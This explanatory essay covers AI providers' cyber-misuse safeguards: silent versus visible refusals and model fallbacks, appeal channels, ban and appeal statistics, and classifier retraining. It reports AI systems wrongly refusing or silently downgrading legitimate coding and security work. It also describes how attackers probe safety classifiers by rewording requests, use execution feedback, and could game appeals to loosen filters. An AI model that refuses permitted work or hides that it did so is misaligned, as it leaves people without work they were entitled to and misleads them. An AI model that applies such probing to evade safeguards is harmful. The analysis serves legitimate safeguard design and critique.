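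With a visible safeguard, an attacker can try fifty versions of a request and keep the ones that don't produce a notice. In the earlier example of a classifier that scores requests from 0 to 100, rewording took 15 points off harmful requests that normally scored above 80. The provider therefore had to block everything above 65, including much legitimate work. If the attacker gets no notice, he can't easily tell which rewording succeeded, so the provider can set the threshold closer to 80 and wrongly flag fewer people.

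This argument is weaker for coding than for conversation, because an attacker can run the code. If one version of a request produces a program that passes his tests and another doesn't, he learns something about the safeguard even without a notice. Hiding the flag makes his search noisier and slower, but an execution feedback loop is designed for that kind of search.

An innocent developer is in a worse position because she isn't looking for a safeguard. She assumes a failed test reflects a mistake in her code, so she keeps debugging. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly affects 10 of 100,000 requests and wastes five hours each time, while a visible one affects 100 and wastes 15 minutes each time. The hidden safeguard has a tenth of the false positives but wastes 50 hours instead of 25. These numbers are invented, but they show how a safeguard with a lower false-positive rate can still waste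 more of developers' time.

If she doesn't know about a block, she also won't appeal it, clear the conversation or try another model, and the provider won't receive complaints that might reveal its errors. Anthropic's claim of very few false positives would have been hard for anyone outside the company to check. The post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that the border between frontier development and other AI research is blurry, and that such classifiers have often flagged legitimate work. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics also objected on principle, because they felt a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't.

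Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of the launch. It apologised and called the hidden approach "the wrong tradeoff". It said flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and API users would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also warned that the change would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers, according to a longer copy of the statement that frb1 posted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

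The increase may not have lasted. By September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier model development, but not cybersecurity, among the categories in which it measured low volumes of false positives. The company gives no figures, but the listing suggests that a visible safeguard doesn't need to stay broad for long, at least when its target is narrow.

For the categories on that list, Anthropic also charges for requests that it refuses before any output, in order to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. Fifty probes therefore cost money even if they all fail. Anthropic doesn't charge for cyber refusals of this kind, which is fair to developers given the higher error rate but leaves those probes free.

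Users can also miss a fallback because the software doesn't display it. In February 2026, a Codex subscriber noticed that the tool had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The user's post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), suggests that the cyber checks may have been the cause but doesn't establish it. OpenAI had planned to notify rerouted users, according to a message quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, so the notices were probably missing because the feature was unfinished.

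### Appeals as a second test

An appeal works like a second test that runs only on people who ask for it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a control flags 1,000 legitimate users and 90 attackers. If 10% of the legitimate users appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the provider clears 80 people and leaves 920 wrongly flagged. If 5% of the attackers appeal and 20% of those appeals succeed, about one attacker gets back in.

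In general, if $N$ is the number of wrongly flagged users, $a$ the share who appeal and $s$ the share of those appeals that succeed, the number who stay wrongly flagged is

$$N(1 - as)$$

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Legitimate users cleared | Still wrongly flagged | Attackers who return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 920 | 0.9 |
| Every legitimate appeal succeeds | 100 | 900 | 0.9 |
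| Half of legitimate users appeal | 400 | 600 | 0.9 |
| Half of attackers appeal | 80 | 920 | 9 |

Making reviewers perfect would clear only 20 more legitimate users, while getting half of all wrongly flagged users to appeal would clear 320 more. A provider that wants to reduce wrongful flags this way should therefore start by making appeals easy to find and quick to file. Easier appeals may also attract more attackers, who have little to lose by trying.

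Even a good appeal process barely raises the share of flagged users who are attackers. The share is 8.3% (90 of 1,090) before any appeals and 8.8% afterwards.

The example also assumes that reviewers can tell the two groups apart. A reviewer who sees only the session can't verify authorisation any better than the classifier can. The appeal helps the tester if it includes new evidence, such as a contract that the reviewer can check with the client. OpenAI asks users of its Daybreak programme who contact support to state whether they own the system or have permission to test it, but an attacker can make the same statement.

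### Where users can appeal

Anthropic and OpenAI offer different channels for different decisions, and some of these only collect feedback.

| What the user disputes | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged request | `/feedback` in Claude Code, a thumbs-down in the apps, or an appeal form for API requests | `/feedback` in Codex, or a thumbs-down where available |
| Repeated blocks on approved security work | False-positive escalation form | Support |
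| Loss of access | Appeal form for a banned account, or "Request a review" for an organisation on hold | Support, to regain API access before the 7-day period ends |
| A refused exemption | New application after seven days | Another verification attempt, if OpenAI offers one |

Pressing a thumbs-down reports an error but doesn't unblock the request. Both companies describe this feedback as a way to improve their systems.

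Anthropic's escalation form comes closer to a real appeal. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an Anthropic approval email published by its recipient, the software company Fintable, describes the process. An approved user first checks that the right organisation is signed in and that the work isn't in a prohibited category. If the block still looks wrong, the user submits the details and Anthropic's staff review that specific block. The email gives no deadline for the review and no guarantee that the result will change.

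The 7-day period in OpenAI's API rules implies that a suspension normally ends by itself. A developer can ask support to end it sooner, but the rules don't include a deadline for the reply. Support can do less about exemptions, because it cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

Anthropic recommends reapplying for an exemption mainly when something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. Reapplying can correct a mistake caused by a missing document, but an applicant who already sent everything may get the same answer. In an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic said it expected to wrongly decline some eligible applications, and it also offered an appeal form.

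An appeal is also hard to argue if the user doesn't know what they were flagged for. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, sergeykomlev describes using Codex to build an export tool for his own company's account records. About a day after testing the tool, he received a warning for cyber abuse. He appealed and explained the project. By his account, the reply didn't identify the request or the rule involved, and support then treated the decision as final.

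This is one developer's side, and he received a warning rather than a suspension. Code that exports account records does resemble code that steals them. But if his description is accurate, he couldn't rebut the specific suspicion or avoid triggering it again. Someone later replied in the thread that such information would be useful and promised to pass on the suggestion. Providers have some reason to withhold these details, because the details would also help an attacker probe the classifier.

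### What the appeal counts cover

Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts and appeals. The figures for late 2024 come from its *Platform Security* (2025), and those for early 2026 come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). For late 2025, the number of bans comes from Anthropic's January 2026 edition, and the appeal figures come from the campaign site No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, which attributes them to Anthropic.

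| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These counts cover account bans for every kind of violation, including suspected hacking and creating an account from an unsupported location, and Anthropic doesn't separate them by reason. They also leave out fallbacks, blocked requests and stuck sessions, which are the responses a developer is most likely to encounter. The counts therefore don't measure how often cyber safeguards block the wrong person.

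Few people appealed. In all three periods, appeals equaled between 3% and 4% of bans, even though bans rose almost eightfold between the last two. Many banned accounts may belong to spammers or bots that nobody would bother to defend, so the appeal rate among wrongly banned people could be much higher.

These figures also leave the share of wrongful bans very uncertain. If every overturned ban was a mistake, at least about 0.37% of the bans in early 2026 were wrongful, ignoring the delay between a ban and its appeal. If people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as appeals succeeded, the share would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. That is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, but it could be too low if reviewers reject many honest appeals. Either more careless bans or more generous reviewers could explain the rise in the success rate of appeals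 from 3.3% to 10.6%.

Anthropic's separate reports under the EU's Digital Services Act cover complaint handling for some features of Claude.ai. OpenAI's API rules and help pages on cyber safeguards describe how to complain but don't give the number of complaints.

### When a decision comes too late

An appeal can only save the time that remains when the decision arrives. If a restriction would last for time $T$ and the provider takes time $w$ to reverse it, a successful appeal saves

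$$\max(0,\; T - w)$$

If an appeal takes two days to decide, winning it would shorten a seven-day suspension by five days and would matter even more for a permanent ban. But the developer with the failing login test can reword her request in five minutes or rebuild her session in an hour. The appeal saves her no time, because she has fixed the test or moved the work to another company's model before the provider agrees that it made a mistake.

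She will probably not file one. Describing the problem, finding the request's identifier and removing confidential details could take longer than working around the block. Developers therefore tend not to report errors that waste a few minutes of their time, although these errors may do more harm to developers as a group than a handful of suspensions. Anthropic also warns on its appeals page of longer response times than normal after a recent launch, when a new classifier is likely to be making unfamiliar mistakes.

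A provider could have a second model decide appeals in seconds, but it would do better to run that model on every flag before blocking anyone, because this would also help people who never appeal. An instant appeal might still be useful for letting the user supply missing context, such as the purpose of a test. But a model can't verify the explanation, and an attacker could submit different explanations until one worked.

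### What appeals can teach a classifier

An appeal that comes too late to help one developer can still help others. If reviewers find that the classifier often mistakes system audits for intrusions, the provider can add correctly labelled audits to its training data. In the example above, individual appeals cleared 80 of 1,000 wrongly flagged users. If one recurring mistake caused 300 of those flags, fixing it would spare 300 of the next 1,000 users who would otherwise be wrongly flagged, including people who would never have appealed.

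Changes to a classifier can have effects this large. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The update concerned biology, not hacking, and the figure includes correct fallbacks as well as wrongful ones.

Appeals alone would give the provider a distorted picture of its errors, because some groups appeal more often than others. Professionals know which form to use and can explain why a request was safe, while a beginner may conclude that her question was forbidden. Suppose the 1,000 wrongly flagged users are 800 ordinary developers, of whom 5% appeal, and 200 security researchers, of whom 30% appeal. The provider receives 40 appeals from developers and 60 from researchers. A team that divided its effort in proportion to appeals would spend most of it on exploit development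 and network scans, although 80% of the errors affected people doing something else.

Dividing each group's appeals by its appeal rate would correct for this, giving 40/0.05 = 800 mistaken flags in one group and 60/0.30 = 200 in the other. But the provider doesn't know those rates unless it knows how many flags in each group were wrong. It can estimate them by having people review a random sample of flagged cases, whether or not anyone appealed. Reviewers couldn't settle every dispute about authorisation, but they could recognise plain errors such as a blocked date parser.

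Appeals also provide no evidence about missed attacks, since an attacker who gets through has no reason to appeal. A classifier that learned only from successful appeals would become steadily more permissive. Attackers could speed this up by reporting correct blocks as mistakes, which takes one click if the provider takes appeals through a thumbs-down button. The provider therefore has to test each revised classifier on known attacks as well as on the work that the previous version wrongly blocked.
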